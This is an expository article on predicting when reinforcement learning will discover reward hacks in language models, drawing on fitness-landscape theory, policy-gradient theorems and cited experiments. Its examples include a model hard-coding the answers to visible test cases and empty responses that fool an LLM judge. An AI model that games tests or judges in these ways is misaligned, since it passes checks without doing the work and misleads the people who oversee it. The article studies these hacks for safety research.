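# Predicting when reinforcement learning will discover specification exploits

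## Specification exploits, reinforcement learning and fitness landscapes

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. A specification exploit, or reward hack, is behaviour that the grader rewards even though it fails the intended task. The grader may be a suite of software tests, a fixed rule, a learned model of human preferences or a language model acting as judge. Exploits are possible because all of these measure something narrower than what the designer wants.

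Many training runs end without the model learning an available exploit, while in others an exploit becomes the dominant behaviour within a few dozen steps. The theory of fitness landscapes, from evolutionary biology, offers one possible explanation. It addresses a similar question about why a process that favours improvement reaches some good solutions but never reaches others.

### An exploit in a coding task

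In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained small language models on programming problems from LeetCode. In one of their two environments, the prompt includes a few example tests with their answers and asks for the most minimalist code that solves the problem. A program earns 0.5 points if it compiles and 3 more if it passes either the full test suite, typically dozens of cases, or just the examples in the prompt.

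One of the problems asks for a function that counts the ways to colour a grid of a given size. A model produced a program that returns 3 for a one-cell grid, 6 for a one-by-two grid, 580,986 for a five-by-five grid, and 0 for every other grid. The program gets full marks, although it only stores the answers to the visible examples and has no method for counting colourings.

The trained system is a policy, a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. A rollout is a single attempt sampled from the policy. The same policy may write an algorithm that solves the problem in one rollout and a list of stored answers in the next, so the hack rate, the share of rollouts that are exploits, can take any value between zero and one.

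Deng and colleagues use a strict definition of a hack, counting a program only if it passes every visible example and none of the other tests. A partly correct algorithm that happens to fit the examples earns the same reward, but they classify it as "other". Among the programs that pass only the examples, such algorithms are fairly common and plain hard-coding is much rarer, but hard-coding eventually dominates training.

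### Proxy reward, true reward and hackability

The score used in training is the proxy reward. The true reward measures what the designer wanted and is usually unavailable during training. Experimenters can build a good measure of it and withhold that measure from the training algorithm. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained language models on coding problems with an incomplete test suite as the proxy and withheld a complete suite. The pass rate on the proxy rose to 0.86. The pass rate on the complete suite peaked at 0.49 near step 100, then fell to 0.12.

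Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of a proxy that permits this. Write P(π) for the average proxy reward that a policy π collects over an attempt, and T(π) for its average true reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

P(π′) > P(π) and T(π′) < T(π).

A proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. It is unhackable if raising the proxy return never lowers the true return.

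Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each clean room equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner prefers the second outcome. A proxy that rewards both the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot follows a fixed plan, because no such plan scores higher than another while cleaning fewer rooms.

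The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. A policy that always cleans the attic and the kitchen has a proxy score of 1 and a true score of 2. A policy that always cleans the attic and cleans the bedroom half the time averages 1.5 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy the same way the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so scores all policies equally. Considering only policies that already do well on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help.

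A language model samples its responses, so it is a stochastic policy, and a practical grader is very unlikely to meet such a strict condition. If nearly every proxy is hackable, hackability can't help predict which runs an exploit will take over. It establishes only that some change of policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, and training may never make that change. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". They cite earlier experiments by Pan and colleagues, in which optimising hand-built imperfect proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings. They also suggest accounting for the probability that optimisation encounters a given sequence of policies, which depends on how training changes the policy.

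### The training loop

Training repeats a cycle of four operations. The algorithm first draws a batch of prompts and samples rollouts from the current policy. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), for example, used 32 prompts with eight rollouts each, or 256 rollouts per step, for 300 steps. The grader then scores every rollout. Next, the algorithm converts the scores into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each rollout did than some average. Finally, it updates the policy to make rollouts with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. The next cycle samples from the updated policy.

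Most of the recent experiments on language models use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO compares each rollout's score with the average for its group, which is the set of rollouts from the same prompt, so a program for the grid problem competes only with other programs for the grid problem. Suppose that seven of eight programs fail and the eighth stores the visible answers. The eighth scores far above the group's average, so the update strongly reinforces it. If all eight store the answers, or all eight fail in the same way, their scores are equal and the group contributes nothing to the update. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a set of small experiments by an AI company, describes the signal from each rollout as effectively one bit, indicating whether it did better or worse than the group.

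The training loop implies two conditions for discovering an exploit. The policy has to sample the exploit, because the algorithm can't reinforce a response that never occurs. The exploit also has to score higher than the other responses in its group, because equal rewards provide no learning signal. Neither condition depends on the true reward, which the loop never uses.

### Fitness landscapes

The American geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the idea of a fitness landscape in a paper at the International Congress of Genetics in 1932. Gavrilets explains in *Navigating the Landscape of Complexity* that the paper was meant to present Wright's 1931 mathematical theory in non-technical terms. Wright imagined every possible combination of genes laid out in a field, with the fitness of each combination as its height. Five genes with two versions each give 32 combinations, and each combination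 has five neighbours that differ from it by one gene.

Wright expected real fitness landscapes to have an enormous number of separate peaks. He wrote that in such a landscape "selection will easily carry the species to the nearest peak". There may be higher peaks beyond valleys of lower fitness, but selection alone won't take the species down into a valley. *Sewall Wright's adaptive landscapes* (Pigliucci, 2008) quotes Wright's conclusion that evolution needs some large-scale mechanism of trial and error to get from lower peaks to higher ones.

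Computer scientists have since turned the picture into a definition. A fitness landscape consists of a set of candidates, a rule for which candidates are neighbours, and a score for each candidate. Gasse, Heinen and colleagues (2026), in *Combinatorial Landscape Analysis for Dominating Set and Vertex Coloring*, define the main features in these terms. They look for low scores, but the definitions carry over to high ones:

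- A peak, or local optimum, is a candidate that scores better than all its neighbours. The global optimum is the best candidate of all.
- A plateau is a connected set of candidates with the same score. In training, a region that is almost flat has much the same effect, since it gives almost no signal about which way to go.
- A valley separates two peaks when every chain of single steps from the lower to the higher one passes through candidates that score worse than the starting point.

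Ruggedness describes how sharply and irregularly the score changes from one neighbour to the next. *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA* (2025) uses the number of local peaks as a primary indicator of ruggedness. A smooth landscape has just one. *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (2025) cautions that ruggedness alone may poorly describe a landscape where much of the search space is flat, because a search can continue for a long time with no change in score.

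The rule for neighbours is the part of the definition that people most easily overlook. One problem that Gasse and colleagues study is to pick the smallest committee such that each person either sits on it or knows someone who does. In a small case, there are two teams of three, and every person knows everyone on the other team and nobody on their own. One whole team is a valid committee of three. If the only permitted step is to add or remove one person, the search is stuck there, because removing a member leaves that member uncovered and adding someone makes the committee larger. One person from each team would make a valid committee of two, but a valley lies in between. If swaps are also permitted, exchanging one member for someone on the other team keeps the committee valid and its size at three, and then another of the original members can leave. Allowing swaps removes the valley without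 changing the candidates or their scores.

So we have to define a step before we can say that an exploit lies behind a valley. For a language model, the candidates might be single programs, with small code edits as steps, or whole policies, with small shifts in probability as steps. These two choices may produce different peaks and valleys.

Pigliucci also notes that Wright drew his landscape in two dimensions while acknowledging that even by his conservative figures it needed about 9,000. Later theorists argued that with so many dimensions, there may be ways around a valley that a drawing on paper can't show. Pigliucci thinks the metaphor may have led biologists to spend decades studying how populations cross valleys that do not exist.

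### Whether, which and when

A landscape explanation of exploits would be roughly that an exploit is a high peak in proxy reward, training climbs, and the terrain between the starting policy and the peak determines the outcome. Testing this explanation requires separating three outcomes: whether training finds an exploit at all, which exploit it finds first, and when it finds it.

The experiments of Lyu and colleagues separate the question of whether exploitation will occur in a run from the question of which exploit will take hold first. Their grader was a language model that compares an answer to a mathematics problem with the reference solution. Empty responses, such as a lone opening bracket or the words "Thought process:", can fool this kind of grader. The experimenters tracked 14 such patterns. In most runs they first planted the patterns in the policy at low rates, because the original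 policy almost never produced them. Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. In some runs, another pattern later overtook the one that took hold first.

Whether a policy will find an exploit is hard to separate from when it will, because every training run ends at some point. A negative result shows only that no exploit appeared within that many steps. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge model a known bias, such as favouring certain words or self-praise, and trained policies against it. Six of their eight settings led to hacking, at points between step 68 and step 478. No hacking appeared in the other two, where the authors suspect that the rewarded behaviour was rare and that much longer training might have brought it out.

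An exploit's onset is the training step at which it emerges. Exploits usually spread gradually from a few rollouts to many, so measuring onset requires a threshold, and researchers have chosen very different ones.

| Study | What the researchers measure | Onset |
|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Share of training rollouts that are hacks | First step at which the share reaches 50% |
| Prime Intellect | Share of responses containing a secretly rewarded word | Step at which the share reaches 50% |
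| Lyu and colleagues | Share of answers to separate evaluation problems that show a given pattern, are wrong and pass the judge | First of two consecutive evaluations at least 5 percentage points above the starting level |
| Wang and colleagues | Gap between the biased and the unbiased score, and share of high-scoring responses that use the shortcut | First step at which both pass a threshold; the most frequent result over 12 pairs of thresholds |

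The variation comes partly from the studies' different purposes. Deng and colleagues want to know how long a run can continue before hacking dominates it, so half of all rollouts is a sensible threshold. Lyu and colleagues want to know which of 14 patterns gets ahead first. A low threshold suits that question, because a pattern that takes over crowds out the rest. They also measure the increase from the starting level, so that the judge's initial mistakes aren't counted as learned hacking. Wang and colleagues work with open-ended writing and medical advice, where no test suite can determine what is correct, so they rely on scores from a second judge without the added bias.

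These choices can change whether a run has an onset and when. In one of Prime Intellect's runs, the grader secretly rewarded the word "Tuesday" in stories about an ancient forest. The word appeared in 0.16% of stories at the start and in 47.7% at step 100, when the run ended. This run has no onset under the 50% rule, but it would have had one well before the end under a rule of five percentage points above the starting level. Wang and colleagues report that the onset of a bias towards a particular format in a single run ranges from step 301 to step 443, depending on the pair of thresholds.

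Studies also need a convention for runs that never reach the threshold. Deng and colleagues assign these runs the last step of training, so their data don't distinguish a very late onset from no onset. The amount of training in a step also varies between studies. Prime Intellect uses 128 rollouts per step and Lyu and colleagues use 256, and their learning rates differ by a factor of 100.

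## Whether the reward surface of a policy has valleys or plateaus

Reinforcement learning has at least three definitions of a single step, and each produces a different reward landscape. The same exploit can be isolated in one landscape and at the top of a steady slope in another.

### Behaviours, probabilities and weights

In the behaviour landscape, each candidate is a single response, such as a program. Its neighbours are the programs a small edit would produce, and its score is the reward it gets. In the grid-colouring problem, a program gets 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more for matching all the visible examples. Suppose we start with a program that returns 0 for every grid and add the three stored answers one at a time. The score stays at 0.5 after the first two additions and jumps to 3.5 after the third, so this route to the exploit crosses a plateau. If one of the edits stopped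 the program from compiling, the score would also dip along the way.

In the probability landscape, each candidate is a whole policy, represented as a table of probabilities over responses. A neighbouring policy moves a little probability from one response to another, and the score is the average reward. Probability can move directly between any two responses, however different they are. A policy that writes the all-zero program 99% of the time and the complete list of answers 1% of the time averages 0.53 points. Moving one more percentage point to the list raises the average to 0.56, without any probability going to the half-finished programs.

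In the weight landscape, each candidate is a setting of the network's parameters, and its neighbours are settings that differ slightly. The score is again the average reward. This is the landscape that training moves through. Changing the weights shifts the probabilities of many responses to many prompts at once, so the network can't always shift probability between responses exactly as the probability landscape permits.

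*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) plotted the reward of four simulated walking and running bodies against either a single sequence of joint torques or the weights of a network that chooses the torques. The surfaces over single sequences had many more separate peaks, and they became rougher as the sequences lengthened from 1 second to 20. The surfaces over weights had almost round peaks. Each plot covers the area around the solution its own method found, so the two sets don't show the same peaks. Even so, a valley between two single behaviours is weak evidence that a policy must cross one during training.

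### Theorems against valleys

For a single prompt, the average reward is the mean of the possible responses' rewards, weighted by their probabilities. Moving probability towards the best response therefore always raises the average reward, so the reward surface over response probabilities has no valleys.

The question is harder when a policy acts several times in a row, because the value of an early action depends on what the policy does later. Theorists usually study the tabular case, in which the policy has a separate adjustable number for every action in every state. A state is the situation in which the policy picks its next action, which for a language model is the prompt plus the words written so far.

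Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that such problems have a property called gradient domination. In simplified notation,

gap ≤ C/(1 − γ) × slope.

The gap is the difference in reward between the current policy and the best one. The slope measures how fast the reward can rise in any permitted direction. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. C measures coverage as the largest ratio, across all states, of how much time the best policy spends in a state to how often training starts there. If C is finite, a policy with zero slope has zero gap, so gradient ascent can't settle at a local maximum that is worse than the best policy.

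If training never starts in some state that the best policy uses, C is infinite and the guarantee is empty. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a chain of H + 2 states with a reward only at the far end, where the reward surface has a very wide plateau and no valley. If the policy gives the correct action a probability below one quarter in every state, the slope at the start is at most (1/3)^(H/4) for long chains. With H = 1,000, that is less than 10⁻¹¹⁹, although the policy is far from optimal. Higher derivatives are tiny too, so methods that use curvature don't help.

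Language models convert internal scores, called logits, into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves that gradient ascent on the logits converges to the best policy, and that the gap in expected reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t updates. The proof requires a tabular policy, a positive probability of starting in every state, and exact gradients. An exact gradient averages over every possible action, including those that a batch of rollouts would miss.

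The coverage condition is hard to meet for language models, because training starts at prompts and never halfway through a response. Treating a whole response as a single action avoids this, since the prompts are then the only states, but the number of actions becomes the problem. From a uniform start over K actions, Mei and colleagues bound the gap by 5K²/t. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-word responses, so the bound is useless at that scale. A trained model doesn't start from a uniform policy, though, and the general bound depends on the lowest probability the policy gives the best action during training.

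Neither result directly addresses valleys, since gradient domination concerns the slope at each point. Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2023) asked whether paths exist between good policies in *Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*. A superlevel set contains all policies that score at least a chosen value. If it is connected, a continuous path joins any two of its members without dropping below that value. The reward surface therefore has no valleys if its superlevel sets are connected at every value.

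Zeng and colleagues proved that in tabular problems, any two policies are connected by a path along which the average reward never falls below the lower of their two scores. The path mixes how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there, rather than averaging their action probabilities in each state. If policy A spends much more time than policy B in some state, the mixture mostly copies A there. The average reward changes linearly along this path from A's score to B's. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and that every policy keeps returning to every state.

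The paper extends the theorem to neural networks, and so to the weight landscape, but only when the first layer has at least twice as many units as there are states. It calls such networks impractical when there are many states, and a language model's states include every possible partial text. No result of this kind rules out valleys in the weight landscape of a real language model.

Zeng and colleagues also show by example that gradient domination and connectedness are independent. A volcano-shaped surface has connected superlevel sets because its rim is a ring, but its slope is zero at the bottom of the crater. Another surface has zero slope only at its two equally high peaks, but those peaks are disconnected.

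### Convergence can take exponential time

A guarantee of eventual success is compatible with a wait that nobody could afford. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed a problem with at most three actions per state. They allowed exact gradients, gave every action the same initial probability and let training start in every state equally often. Softmax gradient ascent still needs at least

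(c₁/η) × |S|^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

updates to bring the average gap down to 0.07, where η is the step size, |S| is the number of states, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. The exponent is itself exponential in 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead the rewards matter.

The delay comes from a chain of key states. Each takes at least about as long as the state two places before it, raised to the power of 1.5. Ignoring constants, if one state takes 1,000 updates, the state two places later takes at least about 32,000, and the state four places later takes more than 5 million. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023), a survey, attributes the slow progress to the best action having a probability close to zero.

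A much smaller example from Mei and colleagues shows such a delay. Three actions earn rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When their starting probabilities are 5%, 1% and 94%, the policy is close to optimal after 100 updates. When they are 1%, 5% and 94%, the policy takes more than 7,000 updates to escape from the second-best action. At the start of this slow run, the logit of the second-best action rises more than four times as fast as that of the best. The second-best action soon dominates, and by then the best action is still rare and beats the average reward by only 0.1.

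Exact gradient ascent with this step size never lowers the reward, so the policy keeps improving throughout the slow run, although someone watching would probably conclude that it had settled on a local peak. An exploit whose reward is only slightly higher than that of the intended behavior could stay hidden in the same way.

### The plateau law

We can calculate the wait for the simplest case, a policy with two behaviours. If the policy chooses the exploit with probability p, and the exploit earns Δ more reward than the usual behaviour, then the exploit's reward is (1 − p)Δ above the average and the usual behaviour's reward is pΔ below the average.

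The softmax update analysed by Mei and colleagues changes each logit by

η × (probability of the behaviour) × (its reward − the average reward).

The exploit's logit therefore rises by ηp(1 − p)Δ, and the other logit falls by the same amount. The difference between the two logits equals the log-odds of the exploit, ln(p/(1 − p)). So, at every update,

growth in log-odds = 2ηΔp(1 − p).

While p is small, the growth is proportional to p. A rare exploit grows slowly because it is rare. Treating the updates as continuous and adding up the time until the exploit reaches 50% gives

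T = [(1 − p)/p − p/(1 − p) + 2 ln((1 − p)/p)] / (2ηΔ),

where p is now the starting probability. For a rare exploit, this is roughly 1/(2ηΔp), so the time is of order 1/p.

A multiplicative update behaves very differently. It multiplies each behaviour's probability by the exponential of η times its advantage and then rescales the results to sum to one. Agarwal and colleagues show that the natural policy gradient, which corrects the gradient for the way softmax squeezes small probabilities, takes this form in tabular problems. The log-odds now grow by ηΔ at every update, whatever the value of p, and the wait is

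T = ln((1 − p)/p) / (ηΔ),

which is of order log(1/p).

With ηΔ set to 0.1, the formulas give these waiting times:

| Starting probability of the exploit | Updates to reach 50%, plain softmax gradient | Updates to reach 50%, multiplicative update |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 540 | about 46 |
| 0.01% | about 50,000 | about 92 |

The step size means something different in each rule, so the useful comparison is down each column. Making the exploit 100 times rarer makes the wait 93 times as long under the plain gradient and about twice as long under the multiplicative update.

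The plain law also explains how an exploit can seem to appear suddenly. When the hack rate starts at 0.01%, about 99% of the wait passes before it reaches 1%. A plot of the rate would look flat for nearly the whole run and then shoot up, although the surface has no cliff and the update rule never changes.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that natural policy gradient needs at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) updates to come within ε of the best reward, regardless of the number of states or actions. This contrasts sharply with the exponential delay that Li and colleagues found, but the bound assumes that the algorithm knows the exact advantage of every action. In practice, training can estimate an exploit's advantage only by sampling it, and a behaviour with probability p turns up about once in 1/p rollouts. Natural policy gradient's multiplicative updates shorten the plateau, but they can't reinforce an exploit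 before it is sampled.

For language models trained with GRPO, the plain law is probably the better starting point. GRPO reinforces the responses it samples, and the factor p in the plain law is how often the exploit appears among them. The law is still only approximate, because a language model shares its weights across prompts, so learning an exploit on one problem can make it more likely on others. GRPO's scaling of advantages also changes how fast the exploit is learned.

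### Surfaces that researchers have measured

Most measurements of real reward surfaces come from video games and simulated robots. *Cliff Diving* (Sullivan, Terry and colleagues, 2022) plotted reward surfaces for 27 widely used environments by shifting the weights of trained networks along two random directions and measuring the average reward at each point of a grid. Easy tasks tended to have broad, smooth peaks. Games with infrequent rewards had large flat regions, very noisy ones, or both. In *Private Eye*, the network was in a wide region of zero reward, with a much higher peak far away.

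They also followed the gradient itself and found cliffs, where the reward holds steady or rises for a short distance and then drops sharply. To test whether cliffs affect training, they compared 12 checkpoints near cliffs with 12 others, using two algorithms. A2C, an older method, lost between 0.3% and 8.5% of its reward after a few updates near a cliff, depending on the settings. PPO, which limits how far the policy can change at each update, kept its reward within 0.2% of the starting value. A cliff can lower the reward when update steps are too long, but it isn't evidence of a valley, because a better policy doesn't necessarily lie beyond it.

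*The Policy Cliff* (2025) uses "cliff" for a different phenomenon. It finds that a small change in the reward function can abruptly change which policy is best. If honest work averages a reward of 0.50 and an exploit averages 0.49, the best policy always does honest work, but if the exploit's average rises to 0.51, the best policy always exploits. The reward surface over policies hardly changes, because it is almost level in both cases. This matters for anyone who adjusts a grader, but it doesn't affect whether training can reach the exploit.

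*Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) showed that in some continuous control problems the reward surface can be so jagged that it has no gradient. This happens because the dynamics are chaotic, so two nearly identical motions drift apart exponentially. The gradient can disappear when the separation grows by more than a factor of 1/γ per step, or about 1% for the common discount factor γ = 0.99. In the paper's plots, the surface for the acrobot, a two-jointed swinging arm, became rougher as γ increased and showed no usable slope at 0.99. The surface for a simple inverted pendulum, which isn't chaotic, was smooth.

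This result doesn't carry over to ordinary language-model training. The fractal argument depends on an unlimited horizon and a continuous range of states. Earlier work cited in the same paper showed that the surface is smooth when the number of states is finite. A language model picks from a finite vocabulary and stops at a maximum length, so its average reward is a finite sum of smooth terms, even if changing a single word can reverse the reward for one response.

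*Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues, 2018) came closest to observing a valley. Its agent starts in one corner of a five-by-five grid, where going right leads to a modest reward and going down leads to a better one. When trained with exact gradients, about 25% of random starting policies ended up at the modest reward. The paper then followed a straight line through weight space from a policy that goes right to one that goes down, and found a sharp valley of poor policies between them.

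They caution that a straight line can miss a path that bends, and the theorem of Zeng and colleagues shows what such a path would look like here. Halfway along the straight line, the agent wavers in every cell and often reaches neither corner. A better path first changes the agent's choices only in the cells down the left edge. The "right" policy almost never visits those cells, so the change barely affects the average reward. The path then shifts the choice in the starting cell from right to down, and the average reward rises steadily. Gradient ascent misses this path because the first part is flat. The agent so rarely enters the left-edge cells that it gets almost no signal about what to do there. Until it has learned that, going down at the start seems worse than going right.

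The failure therefore occurs even without sampling error, but the valley lies along the straight line between the solutions, and other paths may avoid it. When Ahmed and colleagues added a bonus for entropy (randomness in the policy's choices) and gradually reduced that bonus, the share of failures fell to zero. The straight line between the solutions also became smoother, and many directions away from the modest solution now led uphill. In their robot simulations, the benefit depended on the environment.

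An entropy reward doesn't abolish the plateau law, though. With an entropy weight of τ, the growth in log-odds for two behaviours becomes

2ηp(1 − p) × [Δ + τ ln((1 − p)/p)].

With an entropy bonus, the exploit's growth rate still contains the factor p. For Δ = 1, τ = 0.01 and an exploit probability of 0.01%, the bonus speeds up growth by only about 9%. Whether entropy bonuses help exploration in practice is a separate question.

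These measured surfaces are mostly of historical interest for today's language models. The networks were tiny by comparison, and the grid policies had about a hundred parameters. The choice between PPO and A2C is also settled, since GRPO is derived from PPO and normally keeps its limit on large policy changes. The link between infrequent reward and flat regions of the surface still holds, which follows from the factor p in the softmax gradient.

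There is little direct evidence from language models. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral AI's report on its reasoning models, plotted reward around the final checkpoint of one run, on the plane defined by the two directions in which the weights had varied most during training. Along one of these directions, reward and response length rose together until the responses ran into the length penalty and the maximum length. The plot shows no sign of a valley along the way. But directions taken from a run's own path are the least likely to reveal obstacles that kept the run from going elsewhere.

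Random directions would be a fairer test. *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training* (2026) builds on a method by Gan and Isola that adds different random noise to the weights of many copies of a pretrained language model and scores each copy on a small set of tasks. The method is meant to improve models, but the scores could also help describe the reward surface around the original model.

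### What it means for a run to be trapped

A policy can be "trapped" in three ways, each needing a different remedy. In a valley, every available route to the exploit passes through lower average reward. Valleys can't occur in the probability landscape for a single response if the grader gives the complete exploit an above-average reward. They remain possible in the weight landscape, where no theorem rules them out for networks of realistic size. A similar problem arises when an exploit takes several dependent steps and each step loses reward on its own. A route without a dip may exist, as in the grid, but the gradient points away from it.

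On a plateau, the reward surface slopes very gently towards the exploit. The plain law describes this case and holds even with unlimited rollouts per update. Longer training or larger steps would help the policy reach the exploit, but more rollouts per update would only make its slow progress less noisy.

The reward surface can have a slope that the algorithm misses because it draws too few samples. If an exploit has a probability of 0.01% and each step uses the 256 rollouts that Lyu and colleagues used, about 97% of steps would contain no example of the exploit, and a full run of 300 steps would contain about eight. More rollouts make the slope easier to detect, as does anything that makes the exploit more common at the start.

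A flat hack rate is consistent with all three cases. Planting the complete exploit at a higher rate, as Lyu and colleagues did with their 14 patterns, can help distinguish them. If the exploit spreads once it is common enough to sample, the obstacle was its rarity, not a valley. If it dies out, the result is harder to interpret, because the grader may not have rewarded it more than the other responses. Until someone raises the starting rate and trains again, a valley is the more speculative explanation.

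## Measuring ruggedness and what it says about hidden exploits

Planting an exploit at a higher rate helps to show what kept training from finding it, but this only works for exploits that someone has already thought of. Researchers in evolutionary computing have developed measures that summarise a landscape from the scores of sampled candidates, which they use to judge how hard a problem is before running a full search. Developers could check a grader before training if one of these measures could flag a hidden exploit, but the existing ones are poorly suited to this, mainly because a rare exploit has almost no effect on them.

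### Autocorrelation and the NK model

The most common measure of ruggedness starts with a random walk. We pick a candidate, move to a random neighbour, and repeat, recording the score f at each step. The autocorrelation at lag s compares scores that are s steps apart:

ρ(s) = [average of f(t) × f(t + s) − (average of f)²] / (variance of f).

ρ(1) is close to 1 when neighbours have almost the same score and close to 0 when their scores are unrelated. The correlation length, τ = −1/ln ρ(1), is the number of steps over which the correlation falls by a factor of about 2.7. Computing either measure requires a score, a rule for neighbours and a long enough walk, but not knowledge of the best candidate.

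The standard test case is the NK model, which the biologist Stuart Kauffman designed as a landscape with adjustable ruggedness. A candidate is a string of N genes, each 0 or 1. Each gene makes a contribution that depends on its own value and on the values of K other genes, with a separate random number for every combination. The score is the average of the N contributions. Defoin Platel, Verel and colleagues (2007), in *From Royal Road To Epistatic Road For Variable Length Evolution Algorithm*, give the autocorrelation as

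ρ(s) = (1 − (K + 1)/N)^s.

Flipping one gene gives new random values to an average of K + 1 contributions, its own and those of K others. The correlation after one step is therefore the share of contributions that didn't change.

With N = 10, the lag-1 autocorrelation falls from 0.9 at K = 0 to 0.5 at K = 4 and 0 at K = 9. The correlation length falls from about 9.5 steps to 1.4 and then to 0. At K = 0, each gene has a best value regardless of the others, so there is a single peak, and a climber reaches it in five steps on average. At K = 9, every flip redraws the entire score, so one string in 11 is a peak, or about 93 of the 1,024 strings.

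Quite different landscapes can have the same autocorrelation. Neidhart, Szendro and Krug (2013), in *Exact Results for Amplitude Spectra of Fitness Landscapes*, show that the NK model's autocorrelation doesn't depend on which genes interact, although the number of peaks and the accessibility of the highest one do. Which genes interact also greatly affects how hard it is to find the best string, as Jansen (1999) describes in *On Classifications of Fitness Functions*. An exact algorithm can find it quickly if each gene interacts only with the next few along the string, but if the interacting genes can be anywhere, the problem is NP-hard from K = 2 upwards, so no fast general method is known. Evolutionary algorithms, which don't use this structure, perform about equally well on both versions in experiments.

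Researchers also have no agreed threshold for calling a landscape rugged. Rodrigues, Silva and Vanneschi (2020), in *A Study of Fitness Landscapes for Neuroevolution*, treat an autocorrelation above 0.15 as smooth, a threshold they borrow from a different measure. Ye, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Domain-Spatiality Patterns for Configuration Tuning*, treat an autocorrelation up to 0.2 as highly rugged. A landscape with an autocorrelation of 0.18 would therefore be smooth in the first study and highly rugged in the second.

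### Plateaus, peaks and basins

Autocorrelation can make a plateau look like an easy slope, because neighbours with equal scores are perfectly alike. Neutrality measures flatness directly. Iman, Wei and Ahn (2026), in *Diagnosing Optimizer-Landscape Interaction via Representation in Subset Selection Multitasking*, define it as the share of steps in a random walk for which

|f(t + 1) − f(t)| ≤ ε,

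where ε is a small tolerance. Another method is to count how many neighbours of each visited candidate score lower, the same or higher.

Defoin Platel and colleagues used the second method on a variant of the NK model, in which a gene counts as present only if the string contains an unbroken block of the same letter. With blocks of four letters, 98.9% of neighbours had the same score as the current string. Longer blocks kept the autocorrelation high even when the genes interacted strongly. High autocorrelation on its own would predict fewer failed searches, but the search failed more often with longer blocks.

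Information content combines ruggedness and flatness in one number. Each step of the walk gets the symbol +1 if the score rises by more than ε, −1 if it falls by more than ε, and 0 otherwise. The measure then looks at consecutive pairs of symbols:

H(ε) = −Σ P(pq) log₆ P(pq), summed over pairs with p ≠ q,

where P(pq) is the share of all pairs in which p is followed by q. There are six such unlike pairs, and using base 6 keeps the result between 0 and 1. A walk that rises steadily scores 0, as does one that stays flat, while one that mixes rises, falls and flat steps irregularly scores high. Rodrigues and colleagues take the highest value over a range of tolerances, so the only input is the same series of scores that autocorrelation uses.

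Fitness-distance correlation asks whether scores improve on the way to the best candidate. *Deceptiveness and Neutrality* (2009) gives the formula

FDC = covariance of score and distance / (standard deviation of score × standard deviation of distance),

where distance is the number of steps to the global optimum. When higher scores are better, the ideal value is −1. By convention, values of −0.15 or below indicate an easy problem, values of 0.15 or above a deceptive one, and anything in between a hard one. *Fitness landscape of the cellular automata majority problem* (2007) points out that this isn't truly a predictive measure, because it requires knowing the optimum in advance. For a hidden exploit, that means having already found it.

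A local optima network represents each peak in a landscape as a node. *Complex-network analysis of combinatorial spaces* (2012) defines a peak's basin of attraction as the set of candidates from which hill climbing ends at that peak. The weight of the link from one peak to another is the probability that a step from the first peak's basin lands in the second's. Building the network exactly requires a climb from every candidate, which is feasible for the 262,144 strings of an NK landscape with N = 18, one of the sizes in *Local Optima Networks* (2014), but not for the responses of a language model. That work found that higher peaks in NK landscapes tend to have wider basins, which makes them easier to reach from a random start.

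### Landscapes of training settings and generated programs

Researchers have applied landscape analysis to problems close to reinforcement learning, though with different kinds of candidates. In *AutoRL Hyperparameter Landscapes*, Mohan, Benjamins and colleagues (2023) treated each combination of training settings, such as the learning rate and the discount factor, as a candidate and scored it by the reward of the resulting agent. They tried 128 combinations with five random seeds each, using three algorithms on three simulated control tasks, and repeated the measurement at three or four points during training.

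The best settings moved considerably between these points, so a map from early training would have been misleading later. Repeated runs with the same settings often produced rewards that fell into separate clusters. At the last measurement, this happened for 80% of the combinations for PPO and 61% for another algorithm, SAC. The clusters describe the spread of results for one combination of settings, not separate peaks on the landscape, but they suggest that a landscape of average scores can hide a split between successful and failed runs. Exploit discovery may look similar when only some runs find the exploit.

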